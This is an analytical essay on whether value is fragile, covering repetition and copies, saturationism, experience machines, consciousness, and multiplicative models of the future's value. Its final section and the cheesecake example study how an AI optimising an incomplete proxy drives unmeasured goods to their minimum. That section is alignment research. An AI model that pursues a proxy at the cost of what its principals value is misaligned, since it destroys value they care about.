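How the value of repeated instances adds up determines whether a billion exact copies of one excellent life are much better than a single copy, and whether Yudkowsky is right about the mind that replays one experience until the end of time. His other two cases raise separate questions. The false discovery is about whether a feeling keeps its worth when its object is missing, and the unfelt discovery is about whether anything has worth when no one is conscious. One can consistently accept any one of the three verdicts and reject the others.

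### What a second copy adds

In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a cosmos that begins with a Big Bang and ends in a Big Crunch. Either nothing follows, or exactly the same history happens once more, with a duplicate of you living your life. The second run might add as much value as the first, less, or none, or it might make the whole worse.

If we sum value across lives, a second run adds its full value. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory additive when each life, or whatever else bears value, contributes independently to the total. Summing across lives is different from summing across attributes.

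Suppose a future contains either 1,000 or a million equally excellent lives, which are either all different or all exact copies. The values of different lives are added together, and the table shows four ways copies might count.

| How copies count | Second copy adds, compared with the first | 1,000 copies, compared with 1,000 different lives | A million copies, compared with a million different lives |
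| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Less and less, up to a ceiling | 99.8% | 50% | 0.1% |
| By the square root of their number | 41% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Not at all | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The second row uses the formula 1,000*n*/(*n* + 1,000) for the value of *n* copies, so the copies of one life can never be worth more than 1,000. A few copies lose almost nothing, but a million copies lose 99.9%. The damage from missing novelty therefore depends on how large the future is, which was not true of any of the rules for combining attributes. A million copies are still worth about as much as a thousand different excellent lives, whose loss most people would mourn.

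Two copies are substitutes because each is worth less when the other exists. If the second adds nothing, the interaction contrast between them is −1. Evidence that the goods in a life are complements therefore doesn't apply to copies, whose combined value depends on how quickly one makes the next redundant. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives the everyday example that the value of having a child may depend on whether you already have one.

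### Is the copy a second experience?

One argument for giving copies no value is that they aren't additional experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) rejects this view, which he calls Unification. He defends Duplication, the view that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences rather than sharing one.

Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no moral reason to object. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause pain or pleasure. It also implies that your brain might start producing experience tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

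These are good reasons to think that copying a mind creates more experience, but the second experience could still add less value than the first.

Schwitzgebel argues that repeating a good experience adds some value. His example is a goldfish with the thirty-second memory of popular myth, which swims round a ring-shaped pool and enjoys the same reeds and passing fish on every lap as if they were new. If you explained this to the goldfish, it would still want to see what was round the next bend, and Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right to. The example counts against giving copies no value or negative value, but it doesn't show whether the thousandth lap is worth as much as the first, and Schwitzgebel allows that it may be worth less.

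Giving exact copies no value raises another difficulty. An experience that differs only in the shade of one background object is not an exact copy, so it counts in full. The best future might then be a vast number of almost identical lives. Yudkowsky had already ruled out recoloured pixels as a form of novelty, so a theory that agrees with him has to discount near-duplicates as well.

### Saturationism

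MacAskill developed such a theory, *saturationism*, with Christian Tarsney, and set it out in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

MacAskill thinks Variety is better than Homogeneity, but two common principles together imply that Homogeneity is better. If everyone in Variety were raised to the welfare of the best-off person, with their lives still as different as before, some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off. By the *Pareto* principle, that would be an improvement. The improved world has the same number of people at each level of welfare as Homogeneity. According to *anonymity*, only those numbers matter, so the two worlds are equally good, and Homogeneity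 is therefore better than Variety. Average utilitarianism gives the same ranking even though it isn't additive, so giving up addition is not enough to make variety valuable.

Under saturationism, neither principle holds in its general form. The theory places all possible kinds of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each experience adds its welfare to its own point and to the area nearby. The value of each area rises with the welfare there, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. The value of the world is the sum of these values across the map.

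MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of three cells by three. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or bad, and the other eight are for kinds that matter more. An experience of one of those eight kinds spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all adjacent ones, including diagonals. A cell that receives welfare *x* is worth

x / (x + 1)

Suppose a world has 60 units of welfare, all from one kind of experience in the middle of a side of the grid. Six cells receive 10 units each, so the world is worth 6 × 10/11, or about 5.5. If the 60 units come equally from all eight kinds, the world is worth about 7.7. However much welfare we add, the first world's value stays below 6, while the second's can approach 9.

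A monoculture can therefore reach two thirds of the maximum, so value is not very fragile in this example. MacAskill thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that each experience would reach only a tiny area. A monoculture could then achieve almost none of the possible value. But he also says that, for now, we should treat the map and its distances as mathematical structures that yield the theory we want. So the view makes the intuition about endless repetition precise, but it is not independent evidence of how much value is lost through repetition.

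MacAskill supports the intuition partly by considering a single life. He expects that most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time without ever feeling bored, would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over repeating their best possible moment. He also points out that Michelangelo's *David* seems to matter more than its thousandth replica.

MacAskill's follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, connects the theory to fragility. Katja Grace had replied to Yudkowsky that it doesn't seem hard to specify something other than endless repetition. MacAskill answers that, if saturationism is roughly right, avoiding repetition isn't nearly enough. A future full of joyful and very different lives, recognisably descended from human ones, might still cover only a small part of the map. This goes further than Yudkowsky's case, though it concerns what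 fraction of the best future we would get, not whether that fraction would be worth having.

### Better for whom?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse without making anybody's better. MacAskill replies that the same objection could apply to moments within a life. If you choose many wonderful experiences over repeating your single best one, some moments are less good than they could have been, but your life as a whole is richer. This reply works only if a world is like one long life in the ways that matter here. One difference is that a person can remember and compare the moments of their life, whereas different people may know nothing of one another.

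*The Reified Referent*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, sharpens Thornley's objection. In its example, two beings live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second has a wonderful meal. In the other world, both have the meal. The experiences are equally good, so neither being would gain from switching worlds, yet the first world is better according to saturationism. The post attributes this ranking to imagining a spectator who can see into both rooms and is bored by the repetition.

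One reply is that nobody feels the sum of everyone's welfare either. The post's author finds this puzzling and answers that a sum at least counts only things that somebody feels. A commenter pointed out that adding is itself a choice among several ways of combining them.

Other critics think variety matters, but not for its own sake. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* treats variety as a condition under which people develop and find out what is worth wanting, and draws on John Stuart Mill's defence of "experiments in living". If variety mattered only for this reason, a civilisation that had finished finding out what is worth wanting would lose nothing by repeating the best life it had found.

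Saturationism also has trouble with suffering, which MacAskill considers the source of the strongest argument against the theory. If repeated suffering counts for less and less, then adding any given amount of similar suffering, along with one barely good life, can improve a world that already contains enough of it. He could apply the ceiling only to good experiences, but then the worst futures could be astronomically worse than the best are good, and a tiny chance of preventing one could outweigh everything else.

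### Would any capable mind get bored?

A common objection to the replay case is that a mind without boredom could not succeed. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines someone replying that evolution gave us boredom because it is useful. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways of getting what it wants.

In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online resources for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind can estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and seek it out for that reason, without taking any delight in discovery. It can even learn that an odd patch of ground is sometimes worth digging up when there is no obvious reason to do so. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes a similar argument.

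Boredom works similarly. In a textbook problem, you have a row of levers that pay out different rewards, and too little time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some of them, then keep pulling the one that seems best until time runs out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found.

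The answer seems right about exploration as a means, because its usefulness runs out. It leaves open whether training might also give an AI a taste for novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky and Soares grant could happen. In any case, the dispute is about how likely a repetitive future is. Even if every capable mind valued novelty for its own sake, a future of endless replay would be no better.

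### Feelings without their objects

Yudkowsky describes the mind that enjoys false discoveries as "its own experience machine". The term comes from a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines scientists stimulating your brain while you float in a tank, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend and believe it is real. He thought we would have reason not to plug in, and concluded that something besides experience matters to us.

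A hedonist can reply that nothing of value is missing. Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for any being, and that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. On this view, if the false discovery is as pleasant as the real one, it is just as good for the person who makes it. Bramble (2016) discusses a principle that supports this reply, that something can benefit or harm a being only by affecting what her experiences are like. The example assumes that the missing object doesn't affect what the person's experiences are like.

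People who aren't hedonists can also reply this way. *Experientialism* is the wider view that how well someone's life goes depends only on their experiences. Kraut (2024) thinks Plato and Aristotle could easily have accepted it, although they ranked the experience of being a good person far above an oyster's pleasure in food. A good enough machine could presumably supply the experience of being a good person too.

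Nozick's argument doesn't show how much is missing. Suppose a real life is worth 1, a feeling without its object keeps a fraction *r* of its worth, and the machine offers *m* times as much enjoyment as real life. Someone who refuses on the grounds of what is best for them thinks that

m × r < 1

If someone refuses an experience machine that would double their enjoyment, that shows only that *r*, the share of its worth that a discovery keeps when it is false, is below a half. To show that *r* is below 1%, they would have to refuse a hundredfold increase. If they would rather plug in than die, *r* is above zero. Many people say they would refuse the machine, but how many depends on how the question is worded, and some may refuse because others depend on them. That reason would not apply if everyone in the future were inside the machine.

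The future in Yudkowsky's version has a second fault. He calls it "boring and repetitive", because the mind falsely feels that it is encountering incredible novelty. To judge contact with reality by itself, we should imagine a machine whose illusions really do vary. Saturationism counts experiences by default, so a large and varied enough collection of illusions could come close to the best possible score.

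Some of the distaste for Homogeneity may be about what its inhabitants lack rather than about repetition. A commenter on MacAskill's post suggested that a good relationship may require two people who differ, so copies of one happy person would lack something that matters to each of them. Copying a whole community, or an improved version of the Earth, would avoid this problem, and the commenter didn't find the result obviously worse than a more varied world.

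Hybrid theories of well-being fit this case best. But only the radical hybrid theory implies Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it gives no value to a feeling without a worthwhile object.

### A universe that nobody experiences

Of the three attributes, consciousness has the best claim to be strictly necessary. *The Reified Referent* proposes testing any claim about value by restating it in terms of what some being feels or will feel. Whatever fails the test has no value of its own. The author applies this even to truth, valuing it "enormously" but only as a means. A forest with no mind to see it isn't even colourful, since colour appears only when light meets a mind.

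On this view, consciousness is not one more good thing alongside happiness. Torture requires it too. If *c* is 1 when somebody is conscious and 0 when nobody is, and *G* and *B* are the good and the bad that conscious beings experience, then

V = c × (G − B)

Consciousness behaves as an enabler, because removing it lowers the value of a wonderful future to zero and raises the value of a hell to zero. A future without consciousness therefore can't be worse than extinction, which fits Yudkowsky's verdict on a universe with no one to witness it.

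Several views conflict with this formula. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore compared a beautiful world with an ugly one, neither of which anybody could ever see, and held that it was still better for the beautiful one to exist. Schwitzgebel asks what we should hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never interact with. He thinks most readers would prefer simple life to a sterile rock, though microbes presumably feel nothing. MacAskill notes that many people also find value in the natural environment, art or knowledge apart from anyone's welfare. To allow for all this, we can add a term *U* for whatever has value unobserved:

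V = c × (G − B) + U

The verdict then depends on the size of *U*. Moore thought an unseen beautiful object had comparatively little value. But if knowledge is valuable in itself and a machine without consciousness can have it, a universe full of such a machine's discoveries might be worth a lot.

On desire theories, a future without consciousness might still have value, because a desire can be fulfilled without anyone noticing. For example, a parent may want their children to prosper, and the children may do so after the parent dies. If long-dead scientists wanted somebody or something to work out the laws of nature, a machine could fulfil that desire with nobody left to know. One could also say that the machine has desires of its own, in which case a universe arranged exactly as it wants might be excellent. Many people will take this as a reason to count only the desires of conscious beings,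 but that adds consciousness to the theory as a separate requirement.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure that discoveries could be made without consciousness, because consciousness still confused him "to some extent". *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* offers a partial answer with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best humans and is neither happy nor sad. Chess is much narrower than science, so the example doesn't settle whether discovery requires consciousness. If it does, no AI could create a future of discoveries that nobody experiences, but consciousness could still be necessary for value.

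### Theories that accept some of the verdicts

The table shows how much value each of the three futures keeps under several theories, compared with the value it would have if it had the thing it lacks. To keep the cases separate, the future without novelty replays an experience of something real, and the future without real objects contains varied illusions.

| Theory | One experience, endlessly replayed | Varied illusions | Discoveries nobody feels |
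| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonism, with everyone's pleasure added up | All | All | None |
| Saturationism about experiences, in a very large future | Almost none | All | None |
| Radical hybrid of enjoyment and worthwhile objects, added up across lives | All | None | None |
| Desire theory with no requirement of consciousness | Depends on what people want | Little, if they want real things | Possibly all |
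| Unobserved knowledge has value too | Depends on how copies count | Depends on the value of feelings alone | Some, perhaps a lot |

None of these theories is certain to give Yudkowsky's verdict in all three cases. A theory that did would have to combine several parts. For example, it could multiply consciousness, enjoyment and the worth of the real object within each experience, add up the products for each kind of experience, cap each kind's total, and then add the capped totals together. Without consciousness or without real objects, every product would be zero. Without novelty, all the value would come from one kind of experience, so a single cap would limit it.

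The claims about novelty, real objects and consciousness each need their own defence, and the best argument for one can undermine another. The idea that nothing matters unless somebody feels it supports the claim that discoveries are worth nothing if nobody experiences them. But nobody feels the difference between a false discovery and a real one, or between a varied world and a world of copies, so the same idea counts against the other two claims. Anyone who accepts all three has to hold that facts nobody feels can affect how much an experience is worth, even though those facts are worth nothing without any experience.

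## Models of the future's value as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a whole future as a product of several factors. They use this model to suggest that very few of the futures humanity might drift into would be close to the best one.

On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, a *mostly-great* future scores above 0.5, meaning it achieves most of the available value. *Eutopia* is a future close to the ideal. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew might get there because the island is big or because they navigate well. *Easy eutopia* is the view that the island is big, meaning that a wide range of futures would be near-best even if nobody worked out what was best and aimed at it. *No Easy Eutopia* argues against that view.

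### One flaw at a time

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe societies that get almost everything right but make one serious mistake, such as having the wrong population size. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a small population of extremely happy people could miss out on almost all the value a larger one would have. On some rival views, the mistake could be a vast population with lower wellbeing, so no population size is safe on every view. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* lists twelve more issues, including the treatment of digital beings, the use of resources in space and the balance between similarity and diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that getting just one of them wrong could lose much or most of the achievable value, and they conclude that value can be represented as a product of many factors.

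But a single flaw can ruin a future even if its value is a sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main present-day example is factory farming, which gives tens of billions of animals miserable lives every year. This example fits a sum with a large negative term, since they suggest that the suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

The population example involves a product, because total wellbeing is the number of lives times the average wellbeing per life. If a civilisation creates half as many lives as it could, each half as good, it gets a quarter of the possible total. But this product comes from adding up lives, so we can't infer from it whether novelty and experience are complements.

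Forethought's *Better Futures* approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the expected value of the future if we do. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) gives the example of an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. Someone who thinks all goods contribute separately could accept every step, because the multiplication comes from the definition of expected value.

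To learn how attributes combine, we have to consider lives that have every good but one. For example, a civilisation might decide that only satisfied preferences matter, and fill its galaxies with beings who get everything they want but feel nothing. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of an unfelt discovery. If value is a product of attributes, that would explain why such a future seems worthless.

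### Five random factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model treats the future's value as the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average future is worth (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

To see where these figures come from, let *z* be some level of value and let t = −ln z. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of five independent amounts, and the chance that the product exceeds *z* is

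1 − z(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24)

This chance is 0.1% when *z* is about 0.477, which is the 99.9th percentile. At half that value, 0.239, *t* is about 1.43, the bracket is about 4.12, and the chance is about 1.6%. So if we treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, about one future in 64 is mostly-great.

Now suppose that the same five random factors are averaged. When the sum *s* of the factors is between 4 and 5, the chance of exceeding it is (5 − s)⁵/120. Setting this to 0.1% gives a sum of about 4.35, or an average of 0.87. Half of that average corresponds to a sum of 2.17. For sums between 2 and 3, the chance of falling below *s* is

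(s⁵ − 5(s − 1)⁵ + 10(s − 2)⁵) / 120

which is about 31% here. So about 69% of futures reach half the 99.9th-percentile value.

Both calculations use the same random factors, so the difference between 1.6% and 69% comes from how they are combined. The model illustrates what follows if value is a product, but gives no evidence that it is one. *No Easy Eutopia* uses the 99.99th percentile, which would give about 0.6% and 62% instead.

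Each factor in a product is a necessary condition, but that alone doesn't explain this contrast. Two other rules also give a future no value if any factor is zero, and great futures are much more common under both than under a product.

| Rule for five factors | 99.9th percentile | Futures worth at least half of that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.87 | 69% |
| Geometric mean | 0.86 | 41% |
| Minimum | 0.75 | 10% |
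| Product | 0.48 | 1.6% |

The geometric mean ranks futures in the same order as the product, but makes great futures about 26 times as common. Much of the product's severity therefore comes from how heavily it penalises moderate faults, and only gambles can show whether that penalty is right. Suppose you could swap a future that scores 90% on every factor for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. You should accept under the product and refuse under the geometric mean. Both rules imply that getting one big thing wrong would be ruinous, so that claim doesn't settle which rule is right.

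### Are the factors independent, and can they reach zero?

A society that reasons well about digital minds will probably reason well about population too, so the factors are probably correlated. If the correlation were so strong that all five factors always had the same level *x*, the product would be x⁵. The mean would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, but great futures would still be in the minority. About 13% of futures would reach half the 99.9th-percentile value, which requires *x* to be about 0.87 or more.

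Giving the factors a lower limit has a similar effect. If getting an issue wrong can remove at most half the value, each factor should run from 0.5 to 1. With five independent factors, the mean is then 0.24, and about 14% of futures reach at least half the maximum value. In the original model, half of all futures have at least one factor below 0.13. Those futures are common because the model makes every level equally likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill would need separate evidence that a civilisation is as likely to score 10% on an issue as 90%.

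The model also has no futures worse than extinction. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them very unlikely. Letting the factors go below zero wouldn't be enough to include them, because the product of two negative factors is positive, so a future that was terrible in two ways would count as good. Suffering would have to be subtracted instead, as it is in the case of farmed animals.

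### How many factors are there?

| Number of factors | Mean value of the product | Futures reaching half the 99.9th percentile: product | Futures reaching half the 99.9th percentile: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | 17% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.6% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.4% | 89% |

Adding factors makes great futures rarer if value is the product of the factors, and more common if it is their average. Averages of many random numbers cluster around 0.5, so even the best are not very far above the rest, whereas products can differ by many powers of ten. With 100 factors, the mean of the product is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

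A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* argued that such numbers weaken the case for working to make the future better, though they seem to strengthen it by leaving so much room to improve. If the future's value depends on a great many factors, we will still get lots of them wrong after any intervention. Raising its value tenfold might only take it from 10⁻¹⁰ of the best to 10⁻⁹. The commenter thinks we could do far more good if value isn't so fragile in practice, perhaps because better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. The future might then be on course for the best, and we could do good by preventing a catastrophe that would disrupt it, such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship.

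A reply in the same thread accepts the point for 100 factors but not for five. It adds that one could focus on futures in which people have got all but one of the factors right, or try to improve all the factors together. The arithmetic supports this, because doubling one factor doubles the product, but the absolute gain is large only if the other factors are already high.

MacAskill also warns against assuming that the distance from 0 to 1 matters equally on every ethical theory, whether the theory makes great futures easy or hard to reach. So the commenter's argument works best when people are likely to converge on good values, and less well when great futures are easy to reach only because ethics is undemanding.

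The number of factors also depends on how we divide up the issues. Suppose we start with one factor for wellbeing, which averages 0.5. We then split it into two factors, what wellbeing consists of and how to produce it, and give each an independent random level from 0 to 1. Their product averages 0.25, so the split alone halves the expected value of the future. To keep the original average, two independent factors with equal averages would each have to average about 0.71.

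If population and the twelve other issues that Moorhouse and MacAskill list were thirteen uniform factors, the mean of their product would be 1/8,192. But some of the issues overlap. For instance, a mistaken process of moral reflection could cause most of the other mistakes, so counting it separately might penalise the same mistake twice. Without a rule for what counts as one factor, the model can support almost any level of pessimism.

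### Great futures can be rare under a sum too

Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that doesn't depend on the product. They call an ethical view *easygoing* if it rates a wide range of futures as close to the best, and *fussy* if it doesn't. They then ask how the greatest achievable value depends on the resources available.

On an *unbounded* view, there is no limit to how good things can get. The main example is total utilitarianism, on which twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. This is a sum over lives, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it fussy, because a mostly-great future would have to use most of the accessible galaxies, and use them for something close to the most efficient source of wellbeing. If some kind of being gets 100 times as much joy from a given amount of energy as humans do, a universe full of happy humans is worth only 1% of what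 it could have been. Great futures can therefore be rare even if no two goods are complements. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, by a Forethought employee, makes the related point that using only half of space resources well would lose as much expected value as a 50% risk of extinction, if survival otherwise guaranteed a near-best future.

A *bounded* view puts a ceiling on value. This seems to make eutopia easier, but whether it does depends on what the ceiling applies to. Suppose it applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe already contains vastly more value than humanity could add. Humanity can then affect only a tiny stretch of the value curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Doing half as much good as possible therefore achieves about half of the possible gain, much as on a view without a ceiling.

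Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for a range of non-additive theories. Average utilitarianism is an example. If *n* people with wellbeing *w* join a background population of *Z* people whose average wellbeing is *a*, the average changes by

n(w − a) / (Z + n)

When *Z* is much larger than *n*, this is close to n(w − a)/Z. Each new person then adds a nearly fixed amount of value, as on an additive theory. It is uncertain how far this applies to humanity's whole future. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past animals, is at least substantially larger than the present and near-future human population. A civilisation spread across billions of galaxies could outnumber even that population, unless there are many beings elsewhere.

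The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. If the ceiling is low enough to match common intuitions, a civilisation might get close to it with a small share of the accessible resources. Whether this makes great futures common depends on how the view counts bad things.

### Counting goods and bads together or apart

Let *g* be the amount of good in a future and *b* the amount of bad, and let *f* be a curve that rises towards a ceiling. A view can count them jointly,

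V = f(g − b)

or separately,

V = f(g) − f(b)

As an illustration, take f(x) = x/(x + 1) and suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources.

| Units used for goods and for bads | Joint | Separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 and 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 999 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.499 |
| 510 and 490 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| 500 and 500 | 0 | 0 |

With separate counting, a single unit of bads halves the value of the future. More goods cannot make up for it, because the goods are already close to their ceiling. In a larger civilisation, a smaller share of resources does this damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill report in *How hard to achieve is eutopia* that, on a natural way of modelling separate counting, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bads would prevent a mostly-great future.

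Separate counting is additive, since a unit of bads does the same harm however much good there is. Under joint counting, which is not additive, the harm shrinks as the amount of good grows. In the example, avoiding one unit of bads is worth 0.5 to a civilisation with only one unit of goods, but about a millionth to one with 999. Goods and the avoidance of bads are therefore substitutes under joint counting. Value is more fragile here under the additive rule, and a flaw removes little value under joint counting only because it matters less when there is a lot of good.

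Joint counting also has an odd consequence, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. Moving 10 of the 1,000 units from bads to goods raises the value from 0 to 0.95. In a larger civilisation, an even smaller shift in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into eutopia.

A commenter suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off. One more happy galaxy would then barely change either factor, so it would barely change the future's value. This model is still a product, but population size matters little once there are enough people. Someone replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a version of this view. They added that the view would have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look good in expectation.

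Moorhouse and MacAskill think that any view with a ceiling on goodness has trouble with very bad futures, much as saturationism does. If badness is limited too, the view implies that in a very bad world it is worth accepting a high likelihood of astronomical suffering for a small chance of a little happiness. If badness isn't limited, even a small chance of a terrible future can be a reason to prefer extinction. These are good reasons to doubt the easygoing views, but rejecting those views doesn't support treating value as a product, since someone who prefers a plain sum over lives will reject them too.

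### A narrow target can still be hit

None of these calculations gives the probability that the future will be great. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that a narrow target need not make eutopia very unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but planes are common because engineers aimed at flight. The random draws in the toy model describe futures in which nobody is trying to find the best outcome. If people did try, and got each of five factors to about 0.75, even the product would reach half its 99.9th-percentile value.

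People would have to agree on what to aim at, or at least cooperate. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the right values and act on them. People today agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly, a life designed for maximum pleasure might look very different from one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

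They are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want as much total wellbeing as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other accessible galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wants.

Another kind of bargain is possible if the same beings can have both goods. Suppose that some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom. *Convergence and Compromise* raises the possibility that, instead of dividing the galaxies, the two groups could create a society that is both blissful and wise. For someone who values the product of bliss and wisdom within each life, this society could be close to ideal, while divided galaxies would be worth nothing because no life would contain both goods. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such bargains to be harder when each group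 wants to use every available resource in its own highly specific way.

Threats could undermine the bargains. Someone who doesn't care about animals might threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. If goods and bads count separately and there is a limit to how much value the goods can add, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if threats can be prevented, trade could produce a mostly-great future on every kind of view they consider except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

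MacAskill's earlier estimate was that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve under 1% of its possible value. The arguments about aiming and trade raised his estimate to close to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%.

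## What optimisation does to a value left out

Part of the fragility argument is that an agent drives an attribute its goal leaves out down to almost nothing, which it has reason to do if having less of that attribute frees resources for something the goal includes. A future could therefore lose nearly all its value because an agent has pushed one attribute extremely low, even if the attributes don't interact. To judge whether an imagined catastrophe is evidence that goods are complements, we need to separate what the agent does to the attribute from how its loss affects the value of everything else.

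A *proxy* is the imperfect value function that an agent optimises in place of the true one. A school that cares about education but maximises test scores is using a proxy.

### Why the missing attribute falls to its floor

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who tells a robot what to improve. The state of the world is a list of amounts, one for each attribute the person values. More of any attribute is better, but raising it uses more of a fixed supply of resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, called its floor. The robot's proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

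They prove that if the robot's changes converge on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without reducing its proxy score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the score, so the robot would not have stopped there.

This result (their Theorem 1) holds however the attributes combine to make the world valuable, but it depends on the attributes competing for resources. A factory owner who cares only about output won't starve the workers if well-fed workers produce more. The AI that wants only tasty cheesecake keeps exploring as long as exploring improves the cheesecake. The model excludes such cases by assuming that ignored attributes always use up some of the budget.

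### The same outcome under a sum and a product

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true value is the plain sum of the four, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Let every floor be zero.

The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement. The robot raises each of these to √50, or about 7.07, and lowers the other two to zero. The total is then 14.1, or 71% of the best. If the true value were the product of the four amounts, the best state would be worth 625 and this one would be worth nothing.

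The early results might look excellent. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and the robot keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being. The sum of the four amounts rises from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1, while their product rises from 49 to 625 before falling to 0.

The next table shows how much of the best feasible value remains when the proxy leaves out one, two or three of the four attributes. The middle column uses complements with an elasticity of 2, as in the earlier comparison of rules.

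| Left out of the proxy | Sum | Elasticity of 2 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of four | 87% | 65% | 0% |
| Two of four | 71% | 35% | 0% |
| Three of four | 50% | 13% | 0% |

If value is a sum, each of the four attributes contributes a quarter of the best possible total, but leaving one out lowers that total by only 13%, because the robot shifts that attribute's resources to the other three.

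The earlier proof that a simple sum can't have two ruinous losses still holds under optimisation. Suppose that no contribution is ever negative, that the best feasible total is 1, and that the proxy is the true sum with one term deleted. If the deleted term contributes *w* in the best feasible state, the other terms add up to 1 − *w* there. The robot could choose that state, so the state it does choose must score at least 1 − *w* on the proxy. The true total is at least as high, because the deleted term can't be negative. The loss is therefore at most *w*, and at most one omission can be ruinous, however powerful the robot is.

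### Floors below zero

This protection disappears if an attribute can contribute a large negative amount. The squared costs above are unsuitable for showing this, because they make −5 as expensive as 5. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a different cost for two attributes, which we can call happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The true value is x + y, which is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. If the proxy is happiness alone, the outcome depends on how low beauty can go.

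| Floor for beauty | Happiness | True total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −4 | 4.32 | 0.32 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering beauty from 0 to −100 increases happiness by only 0.07, but an agent that gives beauty no weight will still make the trade. If extinction has a total value of zero, then even when beauty can fall no lower than −4, the agent loses 95% of the best feasible value, although the true value is a sum.

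Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 describes when this kind of ruin is possible. Their condition, *compactness*, is that for any level of value, the states that are within the resource limit and at least that valuable form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Roughly, if you go far enough in any direction, you reach a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worse than the chosen level. They prove that compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, optimisation can push the true value below any given level, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough.

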